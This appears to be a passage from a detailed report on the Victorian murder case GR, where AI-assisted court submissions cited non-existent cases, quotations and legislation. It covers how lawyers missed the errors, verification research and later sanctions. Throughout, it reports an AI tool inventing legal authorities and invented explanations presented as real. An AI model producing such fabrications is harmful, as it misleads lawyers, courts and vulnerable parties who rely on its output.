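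The gap affected only children whose cases were in the higher courts. A separate part of the Act clearly allows the Children's Court to remand a child in a youth justice centre after the same verdict. But murder charges go to the Supreme Court, and Elliott noted that the Act had no equivalent provision for that court. Supervision orders in the Children's Court are also limited to six months at a time and, for someone of GR's age, 24 months in total, whereas Supreme Court orders are indefinite.

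Parliament seems to have written the higher courts' rules mainly with adults in mind. The Victorian Law Reform Commission describes a 2010 study by Ruffles of 146 people whom Victorian courts had found not guilty because of mental impairment, the youngest of whom was 19.

The court raised the omission in *GR* because the parties' documents did not deal with it. Both sides answered that the power lay in section 24(1)(e), which allows "any other order the court thinks appropriate". Those words are wide enough to cover remand in a youth justice centre, but there was a respectable argument against reading them that way. Parliament had expressly given the power to the Children's Court but not to the Supreme Court, which might mean that it did not want the Supreme Court to have it. Courts are also reluctant to read general words as giving a power to lock someone up.

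A judge who has to choose between two such readings will want to know how other judges have interpreted the section, what the minister told parliament about the Act, and what the law reform body recommended. The defence's draft cited all three kinds of source, but some of the material it cited for each was invented.

### The joint submissions

The court emailed the parties on Wednesday 30 July 2025 and invited them to outline the extent of its power to remand GR at various locations if it declared him liable to supervision. Elliott wanted joint submissions, or separate ones if the parties could not agree, by 4pm on Wednesday 6 August.

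The defence prepared a draft with the help of AI and sent it to the prosecution. According to Elliott's account, which Meredith reprints, the prosecution's counsel and solicitors reviewed the draft, and at 4.38pm on Tuesday 5 August the prosecution replied that "we agree with the position expressed in the submissions you provided". It invited GR's solicitors to file the document and note the prosecution's agreement. It also intended to file its own submissions about the whole process, and its email included a paragraph from them agreeing that the court could remand GR in a youth justice centre under section 24(1)(e).

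Sixteen minutes later, at 4.54pm, a partner of the firm acting for GR emailed the document to Elliott's associates, who assist him with legal work. The email also went to counsel for both sides and the prosecution's solicitors, and described the submissions as the agreed position of prosecution and defence. The firm formally filed them shortly afterwards, nearly a day before the deadline. No counsel or solicitor for either side had signed them, but the May 2024 guidelines hold those who file a document or rely on it responsible, as well as those who sign it.

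Elliott's chronology establishes that the prosecution approved the defence's document and allowed it to go to the court as a joint one. Woods and the Children's Court of Victoria's *Court Operation* (2026) both state that prosecutors also based their own submissions on the defence's, which the chronology does not support. Elliott does not describe any false citation in a document that the prosecution wrote, and the only paragraph he quotes from its planned submissions relies on section 24(1)(e), which is real.

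### The admissions of 12 August

Elliott was due to hear the case on Wednesday 13 August. While preparing, the court could not find some of the material cited in the submissions, including apparent quotations from its own past decisions. On the morning of 12 August his associates asked the parties for copies of the cases, the law reform report and the Second Reading Speech, in which a minister explains a bill to parliament. Courts use such speeches to work out a statute's purpose.

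Rishi Nathwani KC, GR's senior counsel, replied later that morning. He wrote that the submissions were wrong and that the citations "do not exist". He took full responsibility, apologised and promised an amended version.

Early that afternoon he sent revised submissions, this time on behalf of the accused alone. In his covering email he apologised again and told the court that the prosecution knew what the submissions contained and did not want to add anything. They no longer contained the non-existent cases or the invented quotations from the speech and the report.

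In its next email, the court acknowledged that the defence had filed the first document and that Nathwani had accepted responsibility for it. But the parties had put it forward jointly, so the court directed both the defence, which had drafted it, and the prosecution to explain, together or separately, how it had come before the judge.

Later that afternoon, Nathwani explained that the defence had used AI to help with the joint submissions. This is the first mention of AI in Elliott's chronology. The defence had checked the initial citations, found them accurate, wrongly assumed that the later ones were correct too, and sent the draft to the prosecution for approval. Nathwani again took responsibility and apologised unreservedly. He did so as leader of the defence team, which does not mean he used the AI himself. Elliott does not say who did, or which passages it produced.

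The defence disclosed its use of AI on the day the associates asked for the cases. In *Mata*, Schwartz admitted that he had used ChatGPT ten weeks after the airline warned that it could not find the decisions.

The prosecution sent its own explanation that afternoon. It said it had not checked the joint document "because we ultimately agreed with the conclusion at paragraph 20". It accepted that it should have checked all the references in any document provided, acknowledged that the position was unsatisfactory and apologised.

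That explanation covers only part of the court's request, because Elliott wanted submissions on the extent of his power, which meant the legal reasoning as well as the result. The Children's Court of Victoria notes in its guide that the conduct rules for Victorian barristers also give prosecutors a general duty to assist the court with "adequate submissions of law". A judge can therefore hope for some independent help from the prosecution even when both sides want the same order.

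### The hearing of 13 August

The revised submissions were also wrong. Elliott found that they referred to legislation that did not exist, and that neither defence nor prosecution counsel had properly reviewed them. He raised this at the start of the hearing on 13 August, with GR in court.

Nathwani apologised to the judge on behalf of the defence team. "We are deeply sorry and embarrassed for what occurred," he said, according to CBS News. Woods reports that the prosecutor, Daniel Porceddu, also apologised and admitted he had not read the references and citations in the defence's document. Some web pages misdate the Associated Press wire story to January 2026, but the AI Incident Database has a copy under its original year, *Australian lawyer apologizes for AI-generated errors in murder case* (2025).

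Elliott had expected to finish the case that day. Instead, he and the parties agreed that the defence would file further submissions without the AI errors. The hearing resumed on Thursday 14 August, when he had a third version of the submissions.

### What was false

Across the first two versions, Elliott and the defence identified false material of four kinds:

- Court decisions: the first version cited cases that did not exist, and it contained what looked like direct quotations from decisions of the Supreme Court of Victoria. Nathwani also conceded that cases in it were incorrectly cited and did not apply to the matter.
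- Quotations from a parliamentary speech: the first version attributed invented words to the Second Reading Speech.
- Quotations from a law reform report: it did the same with the Victorian Law Reform Commission's report.
- Statutory provisions: the revised version referred to legislation that did not exist. It also described a provision of the 1997 Act that Parliament had supposedly inserted and later repealed. Parliament had done neither, and the provision had never existed.

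Elliott does not name the invented decisions in his account or say how many there were. He attributes the false legislation to AI but does not make clear whether it was in the first version or was added in the revision.

Some of the four kinds are easier to catch than others. A reader can expose an invented decision by looking it up, but a parliamentary speech or law reform report can be a real document that does not contain the quoted words, so the reader must also search its text for the quotation.

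The speech shows another danger, which is that a language model that has to support an argument may well invent an explanation missing from the real speech. Kalai and colleagues' reasons for guessing in general apply here too. Real speeches often don't address the point in dispute. In *R v Fitchett* (2009), for example, Victoria's Court of Appeal wanted to know why Parliament had included a section of the 1997 Act that requires judges to tell juries what follows from a mental impairment verdict. The judges noted that the Attorney-General had not explained the section when he introduced the bill, so they had to infer the reason.

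The supposedly repealed provision was probably the hardest to detect. A lawyer who cannot find a cited section in the current Act would normally suspect an error, but would expect it to be missing if the submissions said Parliament had since repealed it. Only the Act's amendment history or an earlier version of its text would show that the section had never existed.

The court documents do not name the AI system, so it could have been a general chatbot or one of the specialised legal tools that the May 2024 guidelines described as more likely to be reliable. *GR* therefore provides evidence about how a group of lawyers handled AI output, but very little about any particular product.

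### The verdict and the section 24 ruling

On 14 August Elliott found GR not guilty of murder by reason of mental impairment. He was satisfied that GR had been unable to reason, in the sense the Act requires, about whether his conduct was wrong. He declared GR liable to supervision and adjourned the case so the court could obtain the report and the certificate of available services.

Elliott also held that the Supreme Court could remand GR in a youth justice centre under section 24(1)(e), as both sides had argued. According to the Children's Court of Victoria's summary, he reasoned that no other facility was available, so without this power the court would have had to send GR to an adult prison. He considered it absurd that Parliament would have meant to require this for a very unwell child whom a court had found not guilty, when Victoria had places dedicated to detaining children. Judges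 generally avoid an interpretation with absurd results if the wording of a statute allows another, as "any other order" plainly did.

His second reason came from Victoria's Charter of Human Rights and Responsibilities. Section 23(1) requires detained children to be separated from detained adults, and section 32(1) requires courts to interpret legislation compatibly with human rights as far as the legislation's purpose allows. Elliott held that together these sections supported reading section 24(1)(e) as allowing the court, where appropriate, to remand a child to a youth justice centre.

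This argument is stronger than one based on the general words alone. It also answers the objection that Parliament had given an express power only to the Children's Court. If Parliament had deliberately left out the higher courts, it must have intended adult prison for the children in those courts, and Elliott was not willing to assume that. On this summary, none of his main reasons depends on an earlier decision about section 24. The lawyers could have argued accurately for the same conclusion from the Act and the Charter, without the invented cases.

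A youth justice centre was the most suitable place available, although it was not what the experts had recommended. Dr Kasinathan, who wrote a supplementary report in the case, had advised a specialised inpatient unit for adolescents. *A specialised approach to the application of the CMIA*, a chapter of the Victorian Law Reform Commission's 2014 report, had identified the need for a specialised youth forensic facility. Elliott referred to that report and found that Victoria still had no such unit. The first submissions had attributed invented passages to the same report, even though its actual contents were relevant to GR's future.

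GR would continue to receive outpatient mental health care from visiting clinicians while in youth justice. At 18 he would become eligible for transfer to Thomas Embling Hospital, if it had a place for him. Woods reported that GR was to return to court for a supervision hearing on 5 November 2025. The Children's Court summary of the case, in a guide dated July 2026, mentions the adjournment but no later supervision order.

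### Elliott's conclusions about AI

Elliott discussed the use of AI in a separate part of his judgment. He called the way events had unfolded "unsatisfactory" and said this might be an understatement.

Elliott cited three earlier cases in which judges had commented on the use of AI, and observed that all three concerned self-represented litigants. In one of them, *Nikolic*, a judge of Victoria's Court of Appeal had looked for decisions that the plaintiffs relied on and concluded that they "do not exist in the real world", according to the Children's Court of Victoria. Elliott's own case, by contrast, involved a King's Counsel, a firm of solicitors and the state's prosecutors, all of whom had legal training. He did not cite *Valu* or *Murray*, in which federal judges had already dealt with false references from solicitors.

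He did not object to lawyers using AI, provided someone had "independently and thoroughly verified" what it produced. He did not define those words, but the facts before him suggest what they require. Checking only the first few citations is not thorough, and a check is hardly independent if the lawyer asks the same system whether its answer is right, as Schwartz did in *Mata*, or relies on another lawyer who has not checked either.

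Elliott placed "full and ultimate responsibility" for submissions on counsel, and said the same verification requirement could apply to solicitors who produce or file court documents. This leaves little room for barristers and solicitors to rely on each other to check references. He also called it essential for all litigants and practitioners to follow the May 2024 guidelines, which included an instruction for lawyers to check AI-generated text for errors. Elliott went further by making proper verification a condition of using AI at all.

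He said he regretted having to single out the counsel and instructing solicitors in the case. His remarks on AI contain no reprimand, personal costs order or referral to the regulator.

### What the errors changed

The false submissions delayed GR's verdict, which both sides had already agreed on, by about 24 hours. The court also had to read three versions of the same submissions, and Elliott's chronology for 12 August alone includes six emails about them.

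The submissions had no recorded effect on the verdict, and it is hard to see how they could have had one. The verdict rested on psychiatric evidence about GR's state of mind in April 2023. The submissions dealt only with the court's powers after it had reached that verdict and declared him liable to supervision.

The errors do not seem to have changed the place of remand either, since Elliott accepted the parties' conclusion. This was partly luck, because the invented material supported a position that sound reasoning also supported. If it had supported a mistaken position, neither side would have contradicted it, because both had agreed to the document, and the mistake would have determined where a seriously ill child was held.

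The false authorities supported a correct result, but Elliott could have cited them in his reasons if his associates had not looked for them. He was ruling on a power that the Act did not spell out, and the Children's Court already includes his reasons in its guide.

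## Why several lawyers missed the errors

Four groups could have stopped the first submissions in *GR* before they reached Justice Elliott: whoever drafted them, the defence barristers, the solicitors who filed them, and the prosecution. False material of several kinds got past all four, and more got past a further review a week later. If each group had independently had an even chance of spotting a particular false citation, that citation would have had only about a 6% chance of getting past them all.

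The lawyers' checks were not independent of one another. Only the defence is recorded as having looked up any citations before filing, and it stopped after the early ones. The prosecution read the document to see what it concluded. The public record contains no separate explanation from the barristers or the solicitors who filed the document.

### The drafter

The errors were easiest to catch during drafting, because a drafter who uses AI knows which passages came from it. Searching for each case on AustLII, a free database of Australian law, would have exposed the invented decisions, and searching the text of the minister's speech and the law reform report would have exposed the invented quotations. The defence checked only the initial citations and assumed the rest were accurate.

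Checking only a sample works badly for AI citations, unlike goods from a production line, where a few sound items are evidence about the others. Elliott does not say how many citations there were, but suppose submissions cite ten cases, three of them false, and a lawyer checks four at random. Of the 210 ways to choose four cases from ten, 35 include only genuine cases, so the lawyer has about a 17% chance of missing all three false ones. Checking six at random lowers the risk to about 3%. But if the lawyer checks from the top and the false cases are the last three, even checking seven will miss them all.

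False citations probably tend to come later in a submission. Submissions usually begin with settled principles, which rest on famous decisions that language models tend to get right, and then move to the disputed point. A lawyer who checks the early citations and finds no errors has therefore checked the ones most likely to be correct. This is a plausible account of what happened in *GR*, but the published details are too thin to confirm it.

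It is also unclear who did the checking or who used the AI. *GenAI, Fake Law & Fallout* (2025), a review of 520 court cases involving AI by the University of New South Wales's Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession, states that the instructing solicitors prepared the submissions. The review may have taken this detail from a part of the judgment outside the extract that Meredith reprints, which does not identify who used the AI. Even if the review is right, the solicitors could have been working from somebody else's research. The review also states that neither side checked the material, whereas the defence described a partial check.

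### The barristers and the filing solicitors

The barristers' review should have caught both the cases that did not exist and those that, as Nathwani later conceded, did not apply. The judge could ask them about any authority in the submissions, so preparing for court meant reading the authorities. According to Woods, the court heard that Nathwani and his junior had not properly checked the submissions before the filing. Neither Woods nor Elliott gives a reason specific to the barristers.

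Time pressure probably doesn't explain the first failure. The court had allowed a week, and the defence filed nearly a day early. The document was probably short, since the conclusion the prosecution agreed with was at paragraph 20.

The filing solicitors had the last chance to find the errors before the court did. A partner sent the document 16 minutes after the prosecution agreed to it, which was hardly enough time to verify quotations from a parliamentary speech. The firm may have checked it earlier, but Elliott does not say whether it did. A check by the solicitors would have added less if they wrote the draft themselves, as the UNSW review states, because they would have been rereading their own work. In that case, the barristers were the only defence lawyers who reviewed the draft without having written it.

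No lawyer signed the document, and it went to court without anyone choosing who would sign it. Making that choice would have required the team to think about who would do the last check. A signature alone does not show that anyone checked the citations, however, since Peter LoDuca signed the filing in *Mata* without looking up any of the cases.

### An agreed position and no opponent

The prosecution's counsel and solicitors reviewed the draft when it arrived and could have caught any error a defence lawyer could, but they were considering only the position it took. They later explained, candidly, that they had not checked the document because they agreed with its conclusion. That is easy to understand, since people who already accept a conclusion have little reason to look up the authorities cited for it.

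In a contested case, the other side has a motive to look for weaknesses and must read the authorities in order to answer them. The opponents' lawyers pointed out the false citations in *Mata* and *Ayinde*, and according to the UNSW review, the minister's side did so in *Valu*. In *GR* the prosecution had neither the motive nor the need, so the court had to check the citations itself.

Agreement also made the submissions look more trustworthy than they were. A judge who receives a joint document can reasonably assume that both sides' lawyers have checked it. Here the prosecution mistakenly treated its agreement with the order as a reason not to check the law cited for it. There was nothing wrong with agreeing, since Elliott had invited it and it saves time.

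Elliott does not say whether the prosecution knew that AI had helped with the draft, although under the May 2024 guidelines the defence should ordinarily have disclosed it. If the prosecution did not know, it missed the errors because it trusted other lawyers, as LoDuca did, and its failure had little to do with trusting AI.

### The second review

When the defence revised the submissions on 12 August, it knew that the first version contained fabricated material, so it should have treated every remaining reference as suspect. Elliott found that neither side's counsel had properly reviewed the new version, but he did not say why.

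The remaining errors suggest that the lawyers fixed the faults they knew about without rechecking the rest. The revised version dropped the fabrications that the court's request for copies had exposed. The errors Elliott then found involved legislation, which the court had not asked for. The lawyers also had little time, as the hearing was due the next day.

Four law professors at the University of Minnesota, Bednar, Cleveland, Erbsen and Schwarcz, ran a trial in 2026 in which about 100 law students completed a series of tasks on an unfamiliar area of property law. For the last task, the students had 20 minutes to revise their own legal memo with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Many of the memos got modestly worse, according to Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, an article by a consultant who had commented on a draft of the study. The professors advise lawyers not to use AI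 when tired or under artificially tight time limits. However, every student had AI for the last task, so the result cannot separate the effect of AI from the effect of haste. Elliott also does not say whether the defence used AI again for its revision.

Other lawyers have repeated the error after a warning. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama attorney who learned he had cited an invented precedent, promised it would not happen again, and cited more non-existent cases in the next sentence.

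### How well people catch errors in AI output

Armin Alimardani of the University of Wollongong taught a class of law students to verify AI output and gave them feedback on practice exercises. He then studied the assignments of the 28 students, out of 72, who agreed to take part. He reported in *Borderline disaster*, published in February 2025, that several had still included false material. In LSJ, a magazine for New South Wales lawyers, he explains that entirely invented sources were rare, and that students more often cited a real source for something it did not contain. One wrote that autonomous vehicles could remove nine out of ten cars from urban areas. In the source, that figure applied only to shared "TaxiBots" combined with high-capacity public transport in a mid-sized European city.

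Alimardani calls the likely cause "verification drift". People begin cautiously, but after reading a lot of fluent, mostly accurate text, they gradually come to feel that checking is unnecessary. The defence in *GR* gave a very similar explanation. But verification drift is still a hypothesis, because Alimardani had no comparison group and inferred it from finished assignments. His own marking supports it a little, since he overlooked several errors until he spent hours on each assignment comparing claims with sources.

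Law students did much better in a randomised experiment by Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*. After 80 minutes of training, 66 students each reviewed 12 real debt cases from Los Angeles in which the court had ruled for the creditor, and decided whether the papers met seven legal requirements. Half worked alone, and half saw recommendations from an AI tool. The students with the tool were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on average across the requirements and took 26% less time. They also overrode most of the tool's wrong recommendations, although some accepted errors on questions that students working alone had answered correctly.

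The design of the tool probably explains much of this success. It extracts quotations from the case file, and software confirms that each one is there before the model writes its recommendation. A student can open the highlighted page and compare. The lawyers in *GR* had to look elsewhere for the cited sources, some of which did not exist. The experiment is good evidence that people can supervise AI when checking is quick, but it does not show much about how well they would check a document full of bare citations.

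Effort seems to affect whether people correct AI errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They corrected wrong suggestions less often when a correction took more work, and when they viewed AI more favourably. Checking whether a case exists takes about a minute, but confirming a quotation from a long report takes much longer.

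Professional training gives only partial protection. In a trial summarised in NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers randomly gave some physicians error-free advice and others advice with serious mistakes inserted. About 70% consulted ChatGPT, and those who received the flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

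An earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues most closely resembles the sequence of events in *GR*. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but twelve of the next forty were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists still gave the correct rating.

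| Experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The defence also described a run of accurate early results followed by unnoticed errors. Experience helped the radiologists, but even the most experienced group gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. These percentages should not be applied to lawyers, because rating a mammogram requires judgment and the radiologists had nowhere to look up the answer. A lawyer can look up a citation, so one who checks should do far better. The experiment is more informative about why someone might decide not to check.

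Warnings and rewards have limited effects too. Scientific American reports that researchers at Boston University warned students about ChatGPT's inaccurate summaries of academic sources and its weakness in complex mathematics. Students warned about the summaries checked them significantly more often, but the mathematics warning made no significant difference. Some students said the time limit had cut into their checking. At the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, researchers offered cash for correct answers and gave feedback after every item. Both measures reduced people's deference to faulty AI but did not eliminate it.

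Coming across a fabricated citation may teach people more than a warning does. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 law students and found that those who had come across several fabricated citations scored 4.2 out of 5 for manual verification, compared with 2.8 for those who had never come across one. But checking could be the cause rather than the effect, since students who check more will find more fabricated citations.

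However, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests that people over-rely on AI largely when they have no incentive to review it properly. The survey compared studies of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence. Many of the studies that found this bias had used online workers with no stake in the task. The four studies that found none had all tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. Three others with experts and realistic tasks found only much weaker signs of it.

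On that reading, the lawyers in *GR* should have been fairly safe, because they were experts working on a real case. The defence's failure is somewhat surprising, but the prosecution's is not, because agreement had removed its incentive to check. The experiments did not test senior barristers or prosecutors on court submissions, and their participants worked alone. In *GR*, a draft passed from one group to another, and each could assume that the previous one had checked it. The experiments therefore help explain why the defence stopped checking early, but not so much why the lawyers who received the document afterwards missed the errors.

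### Who is responsible

Elliott held that counsel must take full responsibility for submissions to the court. The best argument for this is practical. When several people share a duty, each can leave the work to the others, which is roughly how *GR* went wrong. A judge cannot inspect a firm's working methods or a software company's training data, but can require counsel to vouch for their submissions. The duty requires no technical knowledge, because counsel can check a citation by opening the judgment. In *JNE24*, decided the day after *GR*, Judge Gerrard said that the fault lies in putting false authorities before a court, not in initially relying on AI. According to the UNSW review, the lawyer in that case had researched with one AI tool, Claude, and checked the result with another, Microsoft Copilot.

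The lawyers in *GR* already had this responsibility, yet none of them checked every reference. Full responsibility determines who must answer to the judge afterwards, but not which barrister or solicitor on a team should do the checking.

Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, bases the case for shared responsibility on New York's court rules and professional guidance, under which lawyers are expected to understand an AI tool's limits and verify its work in proportion to the task. To do that sensibly, a lawyer needs to know how often the tool fails, how badly, and how likely a reviewer is to notice. Williams argues that almost nobody has this evidence, so institutions rely on training, checklists and signatures, and individual lawyers have to guess how much checking is enough. The defence in *GR* guessed that checking the initial citations was enough.

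This argument is strong for summaries of real cases, and even stronger for omissions, which checking citations won't reveal. It is much weaker for invented cases, which were a large part of the problem in *GR*. Williams accepts that citation checking is a defined task with adequate software support. Lawyers need to look up every citation, so they don't need an error rate to decide how many to check.

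Firms bear a clearer share of the responsibility. In *Murray*, Justice Murphy partly blamed a principal who had no system for checking a junior's footnotes, and the UNSW review recommends human review and senior sign-off for any legal document prepared using AI. But a written policy is not enough. Williams describes the American case *Withers v City of Aberdeen*, in which a lawyer filed hallucinated material even though the firm's policy required independent verification. Williams takes this as proof that procedure can't replace evidence about the tool. It could equally support holding the individual responsible, since the firm had given the right instruction and the lawyer had not followed it.

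Workload does not come up in the published accounts of *GR*, and the early filing counts against it as an explanation for why the lawyers missed the errors in the first version. It is still a concern in general. Princeton POLARIS Lab's *Legal Hallucination* tested eight generations of ChatGPT models on 92 legal drafting prompts and found that newer models cite more cases per document, from a wider and less familiar range, so each draft takes longer to verify.

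*When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026), which cites the Victorian case among its examples, argues that fabrication is a foreseeable engineering risk, not a random glitch. Design does make a difference. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) found in a trial with law students that Vincent AI, a legal tool that retrieves sources, did not introduce more hallucinations. But lawyers could also foresee the risk, particularly after two years of publicity and a court guideline that mentioned made-up cases. Nobody has publicly identified the system used in *GR*, so there is no way to judge what its maker should have done differently.

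Software could take over some of the checking, but not yet all of it. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) inserted errors into 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs and asked AI systems to find them. GPT-5 with search caught 84.4% of the errors, but its F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of warnings that are correct, was only 55.0%. These figures imply that about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. A lawyer relying on such a checker would still miss roughly one error in six and would have to open many sound authorities to dismiss the false alarms.

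Elliott's rule is the right way to decide who answers to the court, because the alternatives would leave a judge with nobody to ask. But it doesn't fully explain the errors in *GR*, where several lawyers were responsible for the submissions and none had the specific job of opening every source. Firms and barristers can fix that without waiting for better tools or evidence. The UNSW review suggests keeping a log for each case that records who used AI, for which task, and how they verified the result. If such a log had an entry for each citation, the defence's log would have had blanks after the early citations, and the prosecution could have asked to see it before agreeing.

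## Sanctions against lawyers since August 2025

There is no known public record of a sanction against any of the lawyers in *GR*. In at least seven other matters between August 2025 and September 2026, Australian courts and regulators penalised lawyers over fabricated citations or referred them for investigation. The penalties ranged from a reprimand to the loss of a solicitor's right to run his own firm.

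### Who imposes which penalty

A judge who discovers a false citation can deal with the lawyer directly. The least formal response is criticism in the judgment, which has no legal effect but can harm a lawyer's reputation for years because most judgments are free to read online. A more serious response is a personal costs order, which makes the lawyer pay what the other side spent because of the error, instead of a client who usually knew nothing about it. The amount depends mostly on the other side's legal bill, so it is a poor measure of how badly the lawyer behaved.

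A reprimand is a formal rebuke for conduct below professional standards. Regulators, disciplinary tribunals and the Supreme Court of Victoria can issue one. The court has an inherent power to discipline lawyers, which comes from its status as a superior court and not from a particular statute.

When a judge refers a lawyer, the matter goes to the regulator in the lawyer's home state, which decides whether to investigate and what action to take. The referral is not a finding of fault. The regulator is the Victorian Legal Services Board and Commissioner in Victoria, the Legal Profession Conduct Commissioner in South Australia and the Legal Practice Board in Western Australia. In its 2026 practice note, the Supreme Court of Victoria warned lawyers that relying on unverified AI output could lead to both a referral and a personal costs order.

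An investigation into a lawyer's misuse of AI can lead to a finding of unsatisfactory professional conduct or professional misconduct, according to the Victorian Legal Services Board's *Commissioner Update* (2025). Unsatisfactory professional conduct covers work below the standard of competence and diligence that the public can expect of a reasonably competent lawyer. Professional misconduct is more serious and includes substantial or persistent failures.

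The regulator also controls the practising certificate, a lawyer's licence to work, and can restrict what its holder may do. The most severe penalty is striking off, which removes a lawyer from the profession. In 2025 a Victorian tribunal recommended striking off a solicitor who had sexually harassed and bullied his employees, among other misconduct. None of the Australian AI cases described here has led to this penalty.

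### *Dayal*

The heaviest of the Australian penalties arose from a case that predates *GR* by a year. In July 2024 a Melbourne solicitor in a family dispute gave Judge Amanda Humphreys of the Federal Circuit and Family Court a list and summary of authorities, but neither she nor her associates could find the cases. When the matter returned to court, he admitted that he had made the list with legal software that included AI and had not checked it, according to The Australia Today's *Melbourne lawyer first in Australia sanctioned for using ChatGPT in court case*.

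The software was LawY, not ChatGPT as that headline suggests, according to Legal IT Insider's *Australian lawyer reported to regulator for filing fake Gen AI cases*. LawY is an AI assistant from the legal software company Leap. Two months earlier, the Supreme Court of Victoria's guidelines had cautiously favoured specialised products like it over general chatbots.

The solicitor apologised unconditionally and repaid the other side's costs of the adjourned hearing. Humphreys accepted the apology but still referred him, because she thought it was in the public interest for the regulator to examine such conduct as more lawyers started using AI. Her August 2024 judgment uses the pseudonym "Mr Dayal" for him.

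The Victorian Legal Services Board acted a year later, on 19 August 2025, five days after Elliott's judgment in *GR*. Its *Statement on the ‘Mr Dayal’ matter* (2025) lists the new limits on Dayal's practising certificate. He could no longer work as a principal, operate his own practice or handle trust money (money a firm holds for clients). He could practise only as an employee, with two years of supervision, during which he and his supervisor would report to the Board every quarter.

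The Board's action was the first in Australia against a lawyer's practising certificate over AI use. The acting Commissioner described it as an Australian first, and news outlets called the lawyer the first in Australia to face a sanction over AI. However, Murphy had already ordered the firm in *Murray* to pay costs in April, and another judge had penalised a lawyer four days before the Board acted.

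The Board's decision can seem harsh or lenient, depending on the comparison. The Law Gazette, which covers solicitors in England and Wales, reported that the solicitor could remain in the profession and suggested that English regulators might use the decision as a benchmark. He could still earn a living as a solicitor, but he lost his own practice over a document that he had admitted to, apologised for and paid for. The Board did not explain in its statement how it chose the restrictions.

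### *JNE24*

The penalty four days earlier came in *JNE24*, a migration case that Judge Arran Gerrard decided on 15 August 2025. *‘Legal principles are not slogans’* (Neilson, 2025) reported that a Western Australian lawyer had filed submissions with four citations that either did not lead to a case or did not seem to match the principles he relied on. The court found out in June, when it received amended submissions and emails between him and the other side's solicitors.

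His explanation changed. At the next hearing he said he had researched the cases through the internet, books and articles and must have made a mistake in applying them. Gerrard was not satisfied. In an affidavit (a sworn written statement) later the same month, the lawyer admitted he had become overconfident in AI and had wrongly assumed its results were reliable. He had used a second AI tool to check the first one's research, but that adds little unless the second tool looks up each case in a database.

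The lawyer apologised without reservation, set out measures to prevent a repeat and refunded his client in full. Gerrard ordered him to pay A$8,371.30 in costs and referred him to the Western Australian regulator.

The lawyer said he should have confirmed in a legal database that the citations were accurate. This statement worried Gerrard most. Gerrard held that a lawyer must also find out whether a higher court has overturned a cited decision or distinguished it (declined to apply it because the facts differ), and work out how the decision applies to the client's facts.

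### *Re Walker*

*Re Walker* (2025), a case about a contested will, went to trial in the Supreme Court of Victoria on 26 August 2025, 13 days after Nathwani's apology in the same court. While preparing, Justice Steven Moore found four authorities he didn't recognise in the opening submissions for the dead woman's husband. They supported an argument that the court should pass over her sister as executor and appoint someone independent.

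Moore's staff could not find the authorities and asked the solicitor, Seham Rizkallah, for copies. She sent a corrected citation for one and a corrected name for another, and wrote that she could not obtain the other two. The court's library then told Moore that none of the four existed as cited. He asked for an affidavit, and the next day she explained that she had used an AI research tool, accepted sole responsibility and apologised.

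A fuller account followed on 5 September. Rizkallah had taken on the case a few weeks before trial, when it was poorly prepared. She wrote the first draft of the submissions herself, though she would normally have given that job to a barrister. She found the cases with two paid tools, CourtAid and ChatGPT, which she had not used before. She did not know that they could invent cases and had not read the court's guidelines. She sent the draft to the barrister, who amended it and returned it unsigned. The submissions were already late, so she put her firm's name on them.

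Moore was considering a referral to the regulator. Rizkallah's counsel argued against it and proposed that the court handle any discipline it thought necessary itself. Rizkallah was willing to accept a caution, a reprimand, a fine, the loss of her fees for the submissions or up to A$1,000 in costs. Her counsel also argued that if the judgment named her, the publicity would be enough to protect the public and a financial penalty would be excessive.

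Moore agreed that a referral would serve little purpose. He already had the facts, and her client had dropped the argument that relied on the false cases, so little time or money had been wasted. He found that she had engaged in unsatisfactory professional conduct because she did not know about the guidelines and did not follow them. He reached the same conclusion without the guidelines, because a competent lawyer reads the authorities she relies on.

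He gave her some credit, but not full credit, for a prompt apology and genuine contrition. One of the authorities she had "corrected" was about making a statutory will, not passing over an executor. She had fixed the citation without checking whether the case was relevant, which is the mistake Gerrard described in *JNE24*.

The penalty was a reprimand. Moore thought that, given the number of recent AI cases, deterring other lawyers was a reason to punish her, but he held that deterrence could not justify a disproportionate penalty. He counted the urgency, her clean record and her reliance on the barrister in her favour. Giving her credit for that reliance fits a little awkwardly with Elliott's remarks in *GR*, which Moore adopted, because they leave lawyers little room to rely on each other's checking. In effect, a solicitor's reliance on a colleague can reduce the penalty without excusing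 the conduct.

### *Mertz & Mertz*

*Mertz & Mertz (No 3)*, a family law appeal that became publicly known in December 2025, also involved a King's Counsel. The appellant's lawyers filed a summary of argument and a list of authorities containing fictitious citations, and later replaced these with an amended version without the citations. Stidston (2025) noted in *AI In The Courtroom* that the new version did not identify the changes, and that both versions carried the names of the KC and a second barrister. In *GR*, by contrast, Nathwani told the court that the first submissions were wrong before he sent a replacement.

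After the court made enquiries, the lawyers conceded that AI had been involved. The solicitor, whom the court called Ms G, blamed a paralegal she had since dismissed. She said the paralegal had used AI only to put the list of authorities in alphabetical order and sort it under headings. This could in principle introduce errors, because a language model sorts a list by writing it out again and can alter or add entries. But Ms G did not name the program or describe any training or supervision the paralegal had received. Three appeal judges, Aldridge, Carew and Behrens, found that the way the lawyers' side had used AI "remains opaque" (Neilson, 2025, *Solicitor, 2 counsel referred to regulator for AI use*).

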